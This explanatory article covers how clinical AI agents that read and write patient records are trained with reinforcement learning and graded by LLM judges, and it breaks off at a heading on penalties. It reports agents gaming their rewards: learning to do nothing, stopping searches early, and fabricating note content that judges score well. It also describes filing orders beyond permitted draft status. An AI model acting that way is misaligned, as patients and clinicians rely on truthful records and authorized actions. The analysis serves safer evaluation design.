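# Clinical AI agents that write patient records: how they are trained and what can go wrong

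## What changes when a clinical agent can write to the record

A clinical AI agent is a language model connected to the software of a hospital or clinic. Like a chatbot, it can talk with a patient or answer a doctor's question. It can also carry out tasks in the software, such as looking up a potassium result, filing a diagnosis or preparing a prescription. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a test of such agents built at Stanford University, illustrates the difference with pneumonia. A chatbot can recite the usual hospital treatment, while an agent could calculate a particular patient's risk scores, check her allergies, other drugs and earlier cultures, and queue the antibiotics for a physician to review and sign.

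### The record, its notes and its orders

The electronic health record (the record) is the shared store of notes, test results, orders and lists that all of a patient's clinicians work from. Some of it is structured, such as the medication and allergy lists, which hold coded items that software can search and compare. Much of the rest is prose, mainly the notes that clinicians write after each visit. These often follow the SOAP format, which has four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician observes or measures), assessment (what the clinician thinks is wrong) and plan (what should happen next). For example, "I came out in hives after amoxicillin" goes in the subjective part, while a rash that the doctor sees on the forearm goes in the objective part. An agent that only exchanges text with a patient can't examine them, so any physical finding it puts in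 a note has to come from the record or from someone who did the examination.

An order is an entry that directs someone to act, such as a laboratory to draw blood, a pharmacy to dispense a drug, or another clinic to book an appointment. Notes and orders can both be held as drafts until a clinician signs them. By signing, the clinician accepts responsibility for the text or the order, and for most orders also authorizes other people to carry it out.

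### Reading and writing through FHIR

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers give it descriptions of functions in other software, and the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, to use one. The software runs the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. An application programming interface (API) is the list of requests that a program accepts. A documentation API is a set of tool calls through which an agent submits diagnoses, plans, notes and summaries.

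For the record itself, the standard format and web interface is FHIR, short for Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources. As Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, describe it, FHIR stores each fact as a small document called a resource. A resource has a type, such as Patient, Observation (a measurement or test result) or MedicationRequest (a drug order), and it points to related resources, so that a blood pressure points to the patient it belongs to. A read request fetches resources. This one, shortened from an example by Jiang and colleagues, fetches a patient's results for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar:

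`GET Observation?code=A1C&patient=S1876702`

A write request creates a resource. One of the tasks in *MedAgentBench* is to document a blood pressure that a clinician has just taken. In simplified form, the agent has to send something like this:

`POST Observation {"patient": "S1876702", "code": "BP", "value": "118/77 mmHg"}`

The two requests look much alike, and a model that can produce one can produce the other. But only the POST changes the record, adding an entry that the next reader will find. Jiang and colleagues gave their agents six functions that search the record and three that create entries for vital signs, drug orders and procedures.

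FHIR standardizes the form of a request but leaves much of the content to each hospital, so two hospitals can store the same clinical fact under different resource types or codes. Knorr and colleagues warn that one malformed search term can return an empty result without an error message. An agent that searches for allergies under the wrong code gets the same empty list as it would for a patient who has none. A well-formed write request offers little protection either, because a server can reject a missing bracket but can't verify that the blood pressure was really 118/77.

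### The same mistake in a chat and in the allergy list

Suppose an agent makes this error in a chat and tells a patient that she has no penicillin allergy. Only the patient reads the message, and she is probably the person best placed to object to it. It can still hurt her, for instance if she believes it and takes a relative's leftover amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. But no nurse or pharmacist relies on the message, and no other software acts on it.

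Now suppose the agent files "no known drug allergies" in the allergy list. Her family doctor and pharmacist read the entry, and so does the emergency physician who meets her unconscious two years later. None of them took part in the conversation, and she may never see the entry herself. Prescribing software typically checks each new drug order against the allergy list and warns the prescriber of a clash. With this entry in place, an order for amoxicillin goes through without a warning, and the entry stays until somebody notices it.

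People have already made a very similar mistake without AI. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) concerns staff who recorded a penicillin allergy as an allergy to penicillamine, a drug for Wilson's disease and severe rheumatoid arthritis. In some systems, staff who typed "penicill" into the search box saw only penicillamine, because the box searched for single drugs and penicillin is the name of a drug group. NHS England found 315 relevant incident reports from 2021 to 2023. In one, a nursing-home patient with a known penicillin allergy was given penicillin for an infection and died of the allergic reaction. The family doctor's record listed penicillamine as the allergen. The reports classed all the other incidents as low or no harm, which NHS England credits to staff who spotted the problem in time.

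Record sharing makes this worse, since a wrong allergy status entered in one place can spread to others. Cleaning up is slow, and the alert gave organisations a year, until 20 November 2026, to list every patient with a penicillamine allergy, have a clinician review each case and correct all the systems involved. Duplicate entries help a little, because a second entry could still trigger a warning. *Incorrect Recording of Penicillamine Allergy* (2026), a follow-up by Bedfordshire, Luton and Milton Keynes ICB, the NHS body for one part of England, found that about 4% of the patients with a probably mistaken entry had no separate entry for penicillin allergy.

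An agent should not record an allergy whenever it is in doubt, because a false label can harm the patient. About 6% of people's records carry a penicillin allergy label, according to NHS England, and up to 90–95% of those labels are thought to be inaccurate. Patients with the label get other antibiotics, which often treat serious infections less well and lead to longer hospital stays and more resistant bacteria. Judging an agent by whether it agrees with the existing record can therefore count correct entries as errors and copied mistakes as correct.

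Clinicians often reuse old text in patient notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed more than 104 million notes from Penn Medicine, a health system in Pennsylvania. They marked every run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes, and 50.1% of all words fell inside such a run. Of the duplicated text, 45.9% came from a note by a different author. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. These figures come from a single health system. Some matches reflect shared templates, but the method misses paraphrase, so the true amount of repetition is likely higher.

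Steinkamp and colleagues blame record software for the copying, not clinicians. The software makes each author start a new document at each visit, so clinicians copy text to keep important facts visible. But clinicians copy false sentences along with true ones, and correcting the original leaves the copies in place. A doctor who finds the same statement in six notes by three authors has some reason to think that three people checked it. An agent that reads the record before writing can also repeat the error in different words, which a search for duplicated text would not find.

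### How accurate human-written records are

An agent should therefore be judged against the accuracy of the notes that people write, rather than against perfection. Researchers have measured that accuracy by asking patients and by recording visits.

Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed patients of three US health systems in 2017 for *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (2020). Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one of their notes, 21.1% had found something they considered a mistake, not counting spelling errors, and 42.3% of those called it serious. Of the 356 mistakes that patients called very serious and the researchers could classify, 27.5% involved diagnoses, 23.9% medical history, and 14.0% medications or allergies. One patient found before an operation that the record omitted an allergy that had already caused anaphylaxis.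 Some patients got a correction quickly, while others described trying for months or getting no reply.

Only 21.7% of the invited patients responded, and nobody checked the reported errors against the record, so some may be disagreements with the doctor. Other surveys give lower figures. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 17.8% of 445 patients had noticed errors. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 12.4% of 210 had, compared with 7.7% in earlier work. These figures count patients who ever noticed an error, not notes that contain one, and patients who read more notes are more likely to have noticed an error. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 9.9% of those who had read a single note reported a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more.

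Recordings give more direct evidence of a note's accuracy, because a researcher can compare the note with what happened. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two hospitals. They identified 1,230 points of discussion that could seriously affect the patient or delay discharge if nobody wrote them down. The notes recorded 67.6% of these correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, and omitted 28.3%. One patient said that she still felt nauseous, but the note recorded that she denied nausea. In another case, a surgeon wanted a urinary catheter taken out, but the note recorded that it should stay in.

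These notes failed mainly by omission, but elsewhere unsupported statements are the bigger problem. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency physicians in specialist training through 180 visits. The physicians documented questions about symptoms in a median of 14 body systems per visit, but the recordings supported a median of 5. Overall, the evidence confirmed 38.5% of the documented symptom reviews and 53.2% of the documented examinations that an observer could have verified. Both the trainee and a supervising physician signed each final note. The likely cause is text that the software fills in automatically, together with the stock phrase that all other systems were negative. Unsupported entries were more common where they mattered less. Among patients with abdominal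 or urinary complaints, 3 of 55 documented abdominal or genitourinary examinations lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat.

Primary care notes contain both errors and omissions. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) compared 49 filmed visits at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics with the notes. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the transcript did not support, and most left out issues that the patient had raised. They also cite an earlier study in which actors posed as patients and secretly recorded 105 visits. The notes from those visits contained 181 false findings and left out 455 others, or roughly two and four per visit.

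None of this shows that AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the note, write better notes than clinicians. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Raters who did not know the source of each note scored the human notes higher for all five visits. Some of the recordings were difficult, with accented speech in two visits, background noise in one and masks in one, according to NEJM Clinician. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a small outpatient trial, compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 against 4.67 out of 5) but clearly lower for thoroughness (3.94 against 4.56). Clinicians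 may write better notes when the note is the whole task than when they have a clinic to run, which could partly explain why the two studies differ, though 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

People also vary widely in how often they make mistakes, which averages hide. Among the junior doctors whom Treloar and colleagues filmed, accuracy on the important points ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%. A hospital that uses one agent everywhere replaces this variation with a single pattern of errors. Staff can learn that pattern and watch for it, but until they do, the same mistake can appear in every clinic at once.

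### Three questions about any entry

An entry should be true and complete. It can fail through fabrication, where nothing in the conversation or the record supports what the agent wrote (many sources call this hallucination), or through omission, where a relevant fact or a needed order is missing. Reducing one tends to increase the other. An agent that writes very little will rarely fabricate, but its notes may be useless. If it is under pressure to fill every heading, it may fabricate because it has to write something under each one.

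An agent that can write to the record must use its tools correctly and stay within its permissions. Even a true statement can do harm if the agent writes it in the wrong patient's chart. One ordering task in *MedAgentBench* has the agent check a potassium level and order 10 milliequivalents of replacement for every 0.1 below a threshold. At a level of 3.2 and a threshold of 3.5, the right order is 30. An agent could read the level correctly and still order 300 in a syntactically valid request. An agent allowed only to draft orders oversteps if it files one as active, even when the dose is right. Hospitals enforce such limits through access rights in the record software and use logs of who changed what to investigate afterwards.

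A clinician's chance of catching a mistake in time depends on whether anyone reviews the entry, how visible the error is, and how soon it can cause harm. A draft gives somebody a chance to look, though the doubly signed emergency notes show how little a signature can guarantee. A wrong dose on the screen is much easier to spot than an allergy the agent never asked about, which leaves nothing to look at. A false allergy entry may do no harm until the patient's next infection, while an order for insulin can take effect within the hour.

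### Reward, and the judge that gives it

How an agent handles these questions depends partly on its training. Language models first learn by predicting text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts a task many times, and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more probable. Nobody has to spell out the right steps in advance. One complete attempt, called an episode, might be a search through a record or a whole visit with a patient simulator, a second language model that plays a patient from a written case. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several episodes of the same case and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

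The score, or reward, is a number that the developers' grading procedure gives to each episode. For an agent that only reads records and answers questions, Knorr and colleagues used the simplest kind of reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and in the required format and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search. Choosing a reward is harder for an agent that writes, because one note contains dozens of statements that can each be true or false, and it can also leave out things it should include. If the reward counts how many expected items appear in the note and subtracts nothing for unsupported ones, training will favour longer notes and do nothing to discourage invented findings.

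Simple code can check a potassium value but can't grade a paragraph of clinical prose, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the agent's output against a written rubric or a known answer. An LLM judge can grade thousands of episodes faster than any panel of physicians could, but it can use only the material developers provide. If they provide only the note, "no known drug allergies" looks like a properly completed line, whether or not the agent asked about allergies. The judge needs the full conversation to check whether the patient mentioned one.

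## Training an agent to search patient records with a right-or-wrong reward

An agent that only answers questions about a record is the simplest kind to reward, because its developers can work out the right answers in advance. Knorr and colleagues trained such an agent from Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. After training, it answered 77% of its test questions correctly. The benchmark's developers had got 50% from o4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model that they gave instructions and tools but did not train on the task.

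### Questions with known answers

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,931 questions about the de-identified records of real hospital patients. The questions come from an earlier collection to which more than 200 healthcare professionals contributed. Typical questions are when a patient last had a phosphate test, or whether a patient received any diagnosis at the first hospital visit. Lee and colleagues obtained the reference answer to each question by running a database query on the original hospital data. About 24% of the queries correctly came back empty. The researchers kept these questions because clinicians also ask about things that never happened.

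The average patient in the set has about 9,000 FHIR resources, or roughly 3 million tokens (word fragments), which is more than a model can process at once, but 80% of the questions depend on two resources or fewer. Agents often looked in the wrong place. One had to count how often a patient had ostomy output (waste collected through a surgical opening in the abdomen) since a certain date. It searched the Procedure resources, found nothing and answered 0. The hospital had stored these measurements as Observations, and the correct answer was 68. Another agent searched for a respiratory rate under the international code, but the hospital used its own code.

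### Three tools, six turns and one number

Knorr and colleagues gave their agent three tools. A retrieval tool fetches every resource of one type for one patient, a Python tool runs code on whatever the agent has fetched, and a tool called finish submits the answer. An episode can last up to six turns, and each tool call, including finish, uses one. To find how often a patient received famotidine, a drug for stomach acid, the agent might fetch the patient's drug orders, print one to see how this server stores the drug's name, then filter and count the orders and submit the answer.

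An LLM judge, the larger model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares the submitted answer with the reference and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. The comparison is easy because both answers are short and the judge doesn't have to read the record. A physician who graded 424 of the same answers agreed with the judge on 96.2% of them. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), another training environment for questions about records, uses a stricter comparison, in which an answer must match the reference in its values, its units and the records it concerns.

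A right-or-wrong reward encourages the agent to guess. An answer with a one in ten chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while admitting that the record is unclear scores 0.

### How GRPO compares attempts

GRPO turns the rewards into an advantage for each episode, a number that indicates how much better or worse it did than other attempts at the same question:

`advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation`

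If four episodes earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. The successful episode gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens that the model wrote in the first episode more probable and those in the other three less probable. On an easier question with three successes and one failure, each success gets 0.58 and the failure gets −1.73, so an episode with the rarer result always gets more weight.

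If all four rewards are equal, each episode's reward equals the mean, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, whether all four attempts failed or all four succeeded. The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

Knorr and colleagues used groups of eight. They limited how much a single update could change any token's probability (clipping) and penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

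### Careless steps in successful episodes

Every token the model writes in an episode gets the same advantage. If the successful episode above included a pointless search and a lucky assumption, both get an advantage of 1.73, the same as the step that found the answer.

On the ostomy question, an agent that looks for ostomy output among the procedures will find nothing. If it answers "0" for a patient who never had an ostomy, it is correct and earns the full reward, so training would reinforce the bad search. Over thousands of questions, the agent should also lose rewards by searching this way for patients who did have an ostomy, so training tends to remove common mistakes. Mistakes that seldom change the answer are more likely to remain.

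Successful attempts do contain mistakes. In *MedUIGym*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated record system that agents operate with a mouse and keyboard. They had one model review another's attempts at 601 tasks, and it found errors in operating the screens on 156, most often a click on the wrong control or record. The agent still earned full credit on 53 of the 156. In some cases it had noticed and corrected the error. In one, it clicked into a notes field instead of saving a vaccine order, then found the Save button. GRPO would reinforce both the mistaken click and the correction.

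A reward for the outcome alone can also teach an agent to stop searching too soon. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small medical model on simulated cases. The model could request findings one at a time, with a small penalty for each, before choosing an action. Average reward often rose even as the agent learned to decide too early. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, it chose an action after one finding, whereas the best possible strategy was to collect four before emergency treatment. Adding a reward for requests that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition improved overall results on the diagnostic task across three training runs. The diagnostic test set included only two dangerous cases, so the evidence on such cases is limited.

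Knorr and colleagues limited the agent to six turns but did not otherwise penalize it for using them. The agent came to use fewer turns, which they count as a gain because accuracy rose at the same time. But the reward can't show whether the agent searched more efficiently or skipped a check that rarely matters.

### From 50% to 77%

Knorr and colleagues tested all models on 424 questions that they had kept out of training.

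| Model | Training on these tasks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 39.3% |
| o4-mini | None | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 51.9% |
| GLM-5 | None | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain GRPO | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO with looser clipping | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | Looser clipping, equal-reward groups dropped | 77% |

Comparing 50% with 77% understates the effect of training because the two scores come from different models. Qwen3-8B itself went from 19.7% to 77%, even though it had twelve turns before training and only six after. Looser clipping, which lets an update raise a token's probability further, made almost no difference. The last recipe also leaves out questions on which all eight attempts got the same reward, so each update uses only questions the model can learn from. Knorr and colleagues report one training run per recipe, so some of the 15-point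 gain could be due to chance.

The agent first learned to answer that there was no matching record. In the test set, 110 of the 424 questions have no matching record, so an agent that always gave the right kind of negative answer could score 26% without searching, which is more than the untrained model scored. With further training, the agent learned to find actual data but lost some accuracy on the questions with no matching record.

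Many of the remaining failures involve medications. On this server, a drug order often has a pointer to a separate resource instead of the drug's name, and the trained agent only sometimes follows it. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that failed to do so. It retrieved 77 drug orders for a patient, found no famotidine in them and answered 0, when the patient had one prescription for it.

The training and test questions all concerned the same 100 patients on one server. Knorr and colleagues stress that much of what the agent learned was how that server stores data. The 77% may therefore not hold at another hospital. They also consider 77% well below what high-stakes clinical use requires.

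Newer general models have probably overtaken this result. Qiao and colleagues tested agents on FHIR-AgentBench questions through their simulated screens, and GPT-6.1 Terra answered 90% correctly, though on only about 40 questions. The best model tested on the full set scored 66.8%. GRPO doesn't reliably bring large gains. Qiao and colleagues trained two small models on a broad mix of record tasks, first on examples and then with GRPO. On FHIR-AgentBench, the larger model rose from 12.6% to 14.3% and the smaller one fell from 12.6% to 8.5%.

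### What changes when the agent writes

An agent that only reads can't damage the record. If it searches the wrong resource type, it loses a turn and can try again. But if an agent files an order in the wrong chart, somebody may act on the order before the agent can correct it. A reward based only on the final record would also miss an order that the agent filed and then deleted. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which concerns agents for education, describes training software that could catch this. The software saves a copy of all stored data before the agent starts, after every tool call and at the end, so changes that the agent later overwrites remain visible.

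Some entries have a right answer that code can check, such as a potassium dose fixed by a protocol, a drug code or the patient's identifier. For the dose, the check only shows that the order follows the protocol. A patient with failing kidneys may need less potassium than the protocol prescribes, and a program that doesn't account for kidney function will mark the standard dose as correct.

### Training on write requests

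Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, tried this with Qwen3-8B and the tasks of *MedAgentBench* and its successor, many of which require the agent to place an order. A 1,340-line program checks each write request against the task's clinical rule. It checks the request rather than changes to the record because the simulated server returns the same data regardless of what the agent has sent.

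Mantravadi and colleagues' first attempt taught the model to do nothing. Many of the original 600 tasks involved patients who needed no order, so an agent could pass 41.7% of the tasks by stopping immediately, without opening the record. Within 200 steps of GRPO, the model had stopped completing any tasks that required action. The team then rebalanced the tasks so that an idle agent passes only 8.9%. In addition to the 1 point for a correct result, they gave 0.10 or 0.25 points for a request of the right type and structure. They deducted 0.15 for an order the patient didn't need and 0.20 for finishing without using any tool. The penalty for an unneeded order is the same for a flu vaccine as for potassium, which is far more dangerous.

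The corrected training barely raised the success rate, from 16.6% to 18.2% on 107 held-out tasks with four attempts each, or about seven more successes in 428 attempts. Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked examples, reached 34.1%. For ten of the 19 task types tested, the untrained model never succeeded, so GRPO had little or nothing to reinforce. Three types also require an exact code for a drug or service. Every wrong code lowers the reward by the same 0.15, so the reward doesn't help the model find the right one, whereas worked examples include it.

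These results don't prove that writing is inherently harder to learn than reading, because Mantravadi and colleagues trained for 89 steps, compared with 3,000 for Knorr and colleagues, and on far fewer tasks. Mantravadi and colleagues recommend starting with worked examples and then using reinforcement learning, but they did not test the combination. *CAREAgent* (2026) used that sequence to train an agent that generates clinical orders. It reports F1 scores, which penalize both wrong and missing items, 0.86% to 5.05% better than those of other agent designs, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

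Hints can help with tasks that the model always fails. In *MedicalRSI*, Wang, Palangi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on *MedAgentBench* tasks. With reinforcement learning alone, the model failed all eight attempts on 42% of the training tasks in the first round and on 19% in the last. They then had the model write a short procedure based on its failures, such as a reminder to use only magnesium results from the past 24 hours, and try again using that procedure. By the last round, only 3% of tasks remained unsolved. The reward for a procedure gives equal weight to patients who need an order and patients who don't, so a procedure that discourages all orders earns little reward even when most patients need none.

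Whether an agent placed an order should be checked in the software's log, because an LLM judge can get it wrong even when it has the full episode. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) simulates an emergency department and logs every tool call. Dent wrote code to recheck 44 criteria that an LLM judge had graded. The code and the judge disagreed 63 times, and in 73% of these cases the judge had given a pass by citing tool calls that were not in the log. Dent trained no agent and warns against using the scores as a training reward in their present form. In a small pilot, agents met 93% of the criteria that reward restraint, so a model could collect many points by doing very little.

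Developers can confirm from a log that the agent filed a note, but not that the note records the patient's history faithfully. If the note says that the patient denies chest pain, developers running a simulation could compare this with the written case used to simulate the patient. But if the case mentions no chest pain and the agent never asked about it, the statement matches the case and is still a fabrication. To catch this, a grader has to check the note against the conversation. The grader also has to catch anything the patient mentioned that the note leaves out, however the patient phrased it. No database query returns a reference answer for these checks, and *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains an agent to write such notes, uses a grading model instead.

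## How ResidencyRL trains one agent to interview patients and write the note

In *ResidencyRL*, published in August 2026, Google researchers describe how they trained a single agent to interview a patient by text and then file the diagnosis, the plan and the SOAP note. They started from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, and trained it with GRPO on complete simulated visits. The agent's entries go to a simulated documentation API, not a real record. After the visit, an LLM judge assigns a reward between −3 and 3 based on the entries and the conversation.

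Google's models also run most of the simulation in which the agent trains. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the cases and grades the visits, and Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patients. If these models make the same medical mistake, the agent can make it too without losing any reward. The team acknowledges this risk and says that avoiding it requires clinical evidence from outside the simulation.

### Generating 57,453 cases

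The pool contains 49,870 ordinary telehealth cases, 5,000 cases that test history-taking (asking about symptoms, past illness and daily life) and 2,583 adversarial cases, in which the patient may hide an emergency or press for unsafe treatment.

For each case, a program draws the patient's age, ethnicity, first name and city from US statistics, along with scores for five personality traits. For example, a patient high in neuroticism exaggerates symptoms, and one low in agreeableness challenges the doctor. Another score, from 1 to 5, sets how much effort the patient puts into replies. The program then picks one of 81 reasons for the visit, such as a sore throat or a refill of anxiety medication. Each reason is equally likely, so gout comes up as often as a cough.

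Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the rest of the case: the symptoms, the medical and social history, the medication list, the correct diagnosis and a ranked list of alternatives, known as a differential diagnosis. It draws the symptoms from DDXPlus, a public dataset for automatic diagnosis. The easiest cases are textbook illnesses in otherwise healthy people. In the hardest cases, a rare disease resembles a harmless one, and the patient has at least four other conditions and gives an unreliable history.

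A separate LLM call then checks each case for errors, such as a diagnosis that is impossible at the patient's age, and accepts, corrects or rejects the case. Because this check is automatic, a medical error that the model misses can stay in the case, and the judge will later treat it as correct.

In each history-taking case, the right diagnosis depends on a fact that the patient won't volunteer. A patient with a painful tendon may mention taking an antibiotic, but the agent has to ask which one, because fluoroquinolone antibiotics can damage tendons. For a bad headache, the fact may be that it began in an instant, which suggests bleeding around the brain rather than migraine. The case file specifies the question that uncovers the fact and the likely diagnoses with and without that fact.

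The adversarial cases cover nine kinds of danger, including abuse, mental health crises, attempts to manipulate the agent and heart attacks that patients play down. History-taking cases make up 9% of the pool, but the team raised their share to 15% during training. It cut the share of adversarial cases from 4.5% to 2%. The third group made up the remaining 83% of training.

### A patient who waits to be asked

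At each turn, the patient simulator receives the full case, the conversation so far and the agent's latest message. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning or tool calls, or the grading rubric, so it can't accidentally confirm a diagnosis the agent is considering.

The simulated patient volunteers the main complaint and any worries, but reveals medications and past illnesses only in reply to a direct question. One generated patient is a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips. If the agent asks what medications she takes, she mentions "a blood pressure pill". She names it only if the agent asks which one, not in reply to a general question such as "anything else I should know?" The drug is lisinopril, which can cause this kind of swelling.

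Some patients also have low health literacy and might describe "the little white heart pill" when the case lists atenolol 50 mg. If the agent records atenolol without finding out more, it is guessing, even if it is right.

The simulator keeps its replies under about 50 words and answers only the first question in a message. If the agent asks about chest pain, breathlessness and fever in one message, the patient might reply only that she has no chest pain. A note saying that she denies all three would then contain two fabricated denials.

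In adversarial cases, the simulator gets extra instructions that set one of three levels of deception. At the mildest level, the patient tells the truth after one direct question. At the hardest, the patient keeps up the deception over several turns and evades even direct questions. Before sending any reply, the simulator checks its draft for eleven listed faults, including being too cooperative and knowing more than the patient plausibly could.

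### Seven tools and a closing action

An episode can include up to 60 dialogue turns and eight tool calls, enough to use each of the seven tools once and then end the visit.

| Tool | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|
| Chart review | Reads the patient's basic details and any other information available before the visit |
| Primary diagnosis | Submits the most likely diagnosis |
| Differential diagnosis | Submits a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with reasons |
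| Urgency | States how soon the patient needs care |
| Management plan | Proposes tests, treatment and follow-up, and the warning signs that should bring the patient back |
| Patient summary | Explains the visit to the patient in plain language |
| SOAP note | Documents the visit for clinicians |
| Closing action | Ends the episode |

Only the chart review tool reads information, and the next six tools submit it. None of them places an order in the sense used in the opening section. The plan may call for a blood test or a new drug, but no test result comes back and the drug has no effect on the simulated patient. The judge's score is used in place of these consequences.

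No clinician reads the drafts during training either, although the design seems to assume that a clinician will review them. The agent loses points if it tells the patient the clinician's management plan during the conversation, presumably because a clinician should approve the plan first.

Since the agent can't examine anyone, an honest SOAP note has almost nothing in its objective part unless the chart supplies a measurement.

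### Other systems stop before the note

Earlier projects that trained medical agents in simulated visits had a narrower task. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DoctorAgent-RL, a small model trained to either ask a question or finish with a diagnosis and advice. It earns up to 5 points for the words its diagnosis shares with the correct one, and up to 5 more for its recommended treatment. It also gains 1 point for each question that the simulated patient answers and loses 2 for each one that the patient refuses. Scoring by word overlap takes little compute and needs no judge that the agent could fool, but it is crude. "Heart attack" scores nothing against its synonym "myocardial infarction", while "type 1 diabetes" gets two-thirds of the points when the right answer is "type 2 diabetes".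 Even so, in a test with 20 real patients, the agent's diagnosis exactly matched the correct one 70% of the time.

*Doctor-R1* (2025) also trains an agent through dialogue and lets it retrieve successful past experiences to guide its questions. DiagAgent, from *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), requests examinations, receives results generated by a second model, and then commits to a diagnosis. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) covers more of the visit, with separate stages and rewards for questioning the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and making the final diagnosis.

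According to *ResidencyRL*, none of these systems trains documentation as a separate action. This is Google's description of competing work, but it matches how Feng and colleagues define their agent's actions. Since these agents don't file notes, their developers didn't need to reward truthful ones.

### How the judge divides three points

The reward in *ResidencyRL* is a clinical score from 0 to 3, minus penalties that can also reach 3:

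`reward = clinical score − penalties`

`clinical score = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 intake + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style)`

The judge scores 26 items, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 5. The software converts each score *s* to (*s* − 1)/4, so a 1 becomes 0 and a 5 becomes 1. It then takes a weighted average within each of the six dimensions.

| Dimension | Maximum points | Material for the judge, besides the true case | Items |
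|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.00 | Plan, urgency, SOAP note | Urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up, safety, overall quality |
| Diagnosis | 0.67 | Submitted diagnosis | Accuracy and ranking, including dangerous alternatives |
| Intake | 0.33 | Transcript, diagnosis | Questions about social history, medications and past illness, symptoms, exposures |
| Communication | 0.33 | Transcript, patient summary | Relationship, gathering information, response to emotions |
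| Documentation | 0.33 | Transcript, SOAP note, plan | The nine PDQI-9 items, explained below |
| Style | 0.33 | Transcript | Natural questioning, no repeated questions, proper ending |

A diagnosis score of 4, for example, becomes 0.75 and earns 0.50 of the possible 0.67 points. Within management, overall quality has a weight of 3, urgency and safety have 2 each, and the other items have 1 each. The documentation items all have equal weight.

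ResidencyRL splits the grading into eight groups of criteria and scores each with a separate call to Gemini 3.1 Pro. If one call graded empathy, drug doses and note formatting together, a strong impression on one could affect the scores on the others. But this also means that no single call assesses the whole visit. The call that scores management receives the SOAP note and the true case but, going by the paper's list of inputs, not the transcript. It can therefore check whether the note fits the case, but not whether the agent learned a fact from the patient or made it up.

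### The nine items for the note

The documentation items come from the PDQI-9, the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument. Stetson, Bakken and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*, tested it by asking two groups of physicians to rate admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. A rater scores how far the note is:

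- up-to-date
- accurate
- thorough
- useful
- organized
- comprehensible
- succinct
- synthesized
- internally consistent

Weiner and colleagues, who used the instrument in their study of veterans' clinics, quote its definitions. An accurate note is true and free of incorrect information, and a thorough one documents all the issues that matter to the patient.

It isn't clear how well the PDQI-9 measures quality outside the kinds of notes it was first tried on. Weiner and colleagues describe it as valid and highly reliable, but they dropped two of its nine items. They dropped "up-to-date" because they couldn't rate it without the patient's other recent notes, and "useful" because they found its definition too ambiguous. In emergency medicine, *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful* (Walker, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that the score failed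 to separate good notes from poor ones.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, an evaluation of an AI scribe, points out that the PDQI-9 also wasn't designed to check whether a note contains particular components. It has no item for allergies, for example, though a missing allergy can lower the general score for thoroughness.

Five of the nine items (organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent) mostly concern how the note reads. Language models are good at this even when what they write is false. Each item is worth one-ninth of 0.333, or 0.037 points. If the judge gives a well-written but false note 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, the note still scores 0.296. If the judge also gives it 1 for being up-to-date, thorough and useful, it scores 0.185, more than half the maximum.

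### Penalties for inventions and other failures

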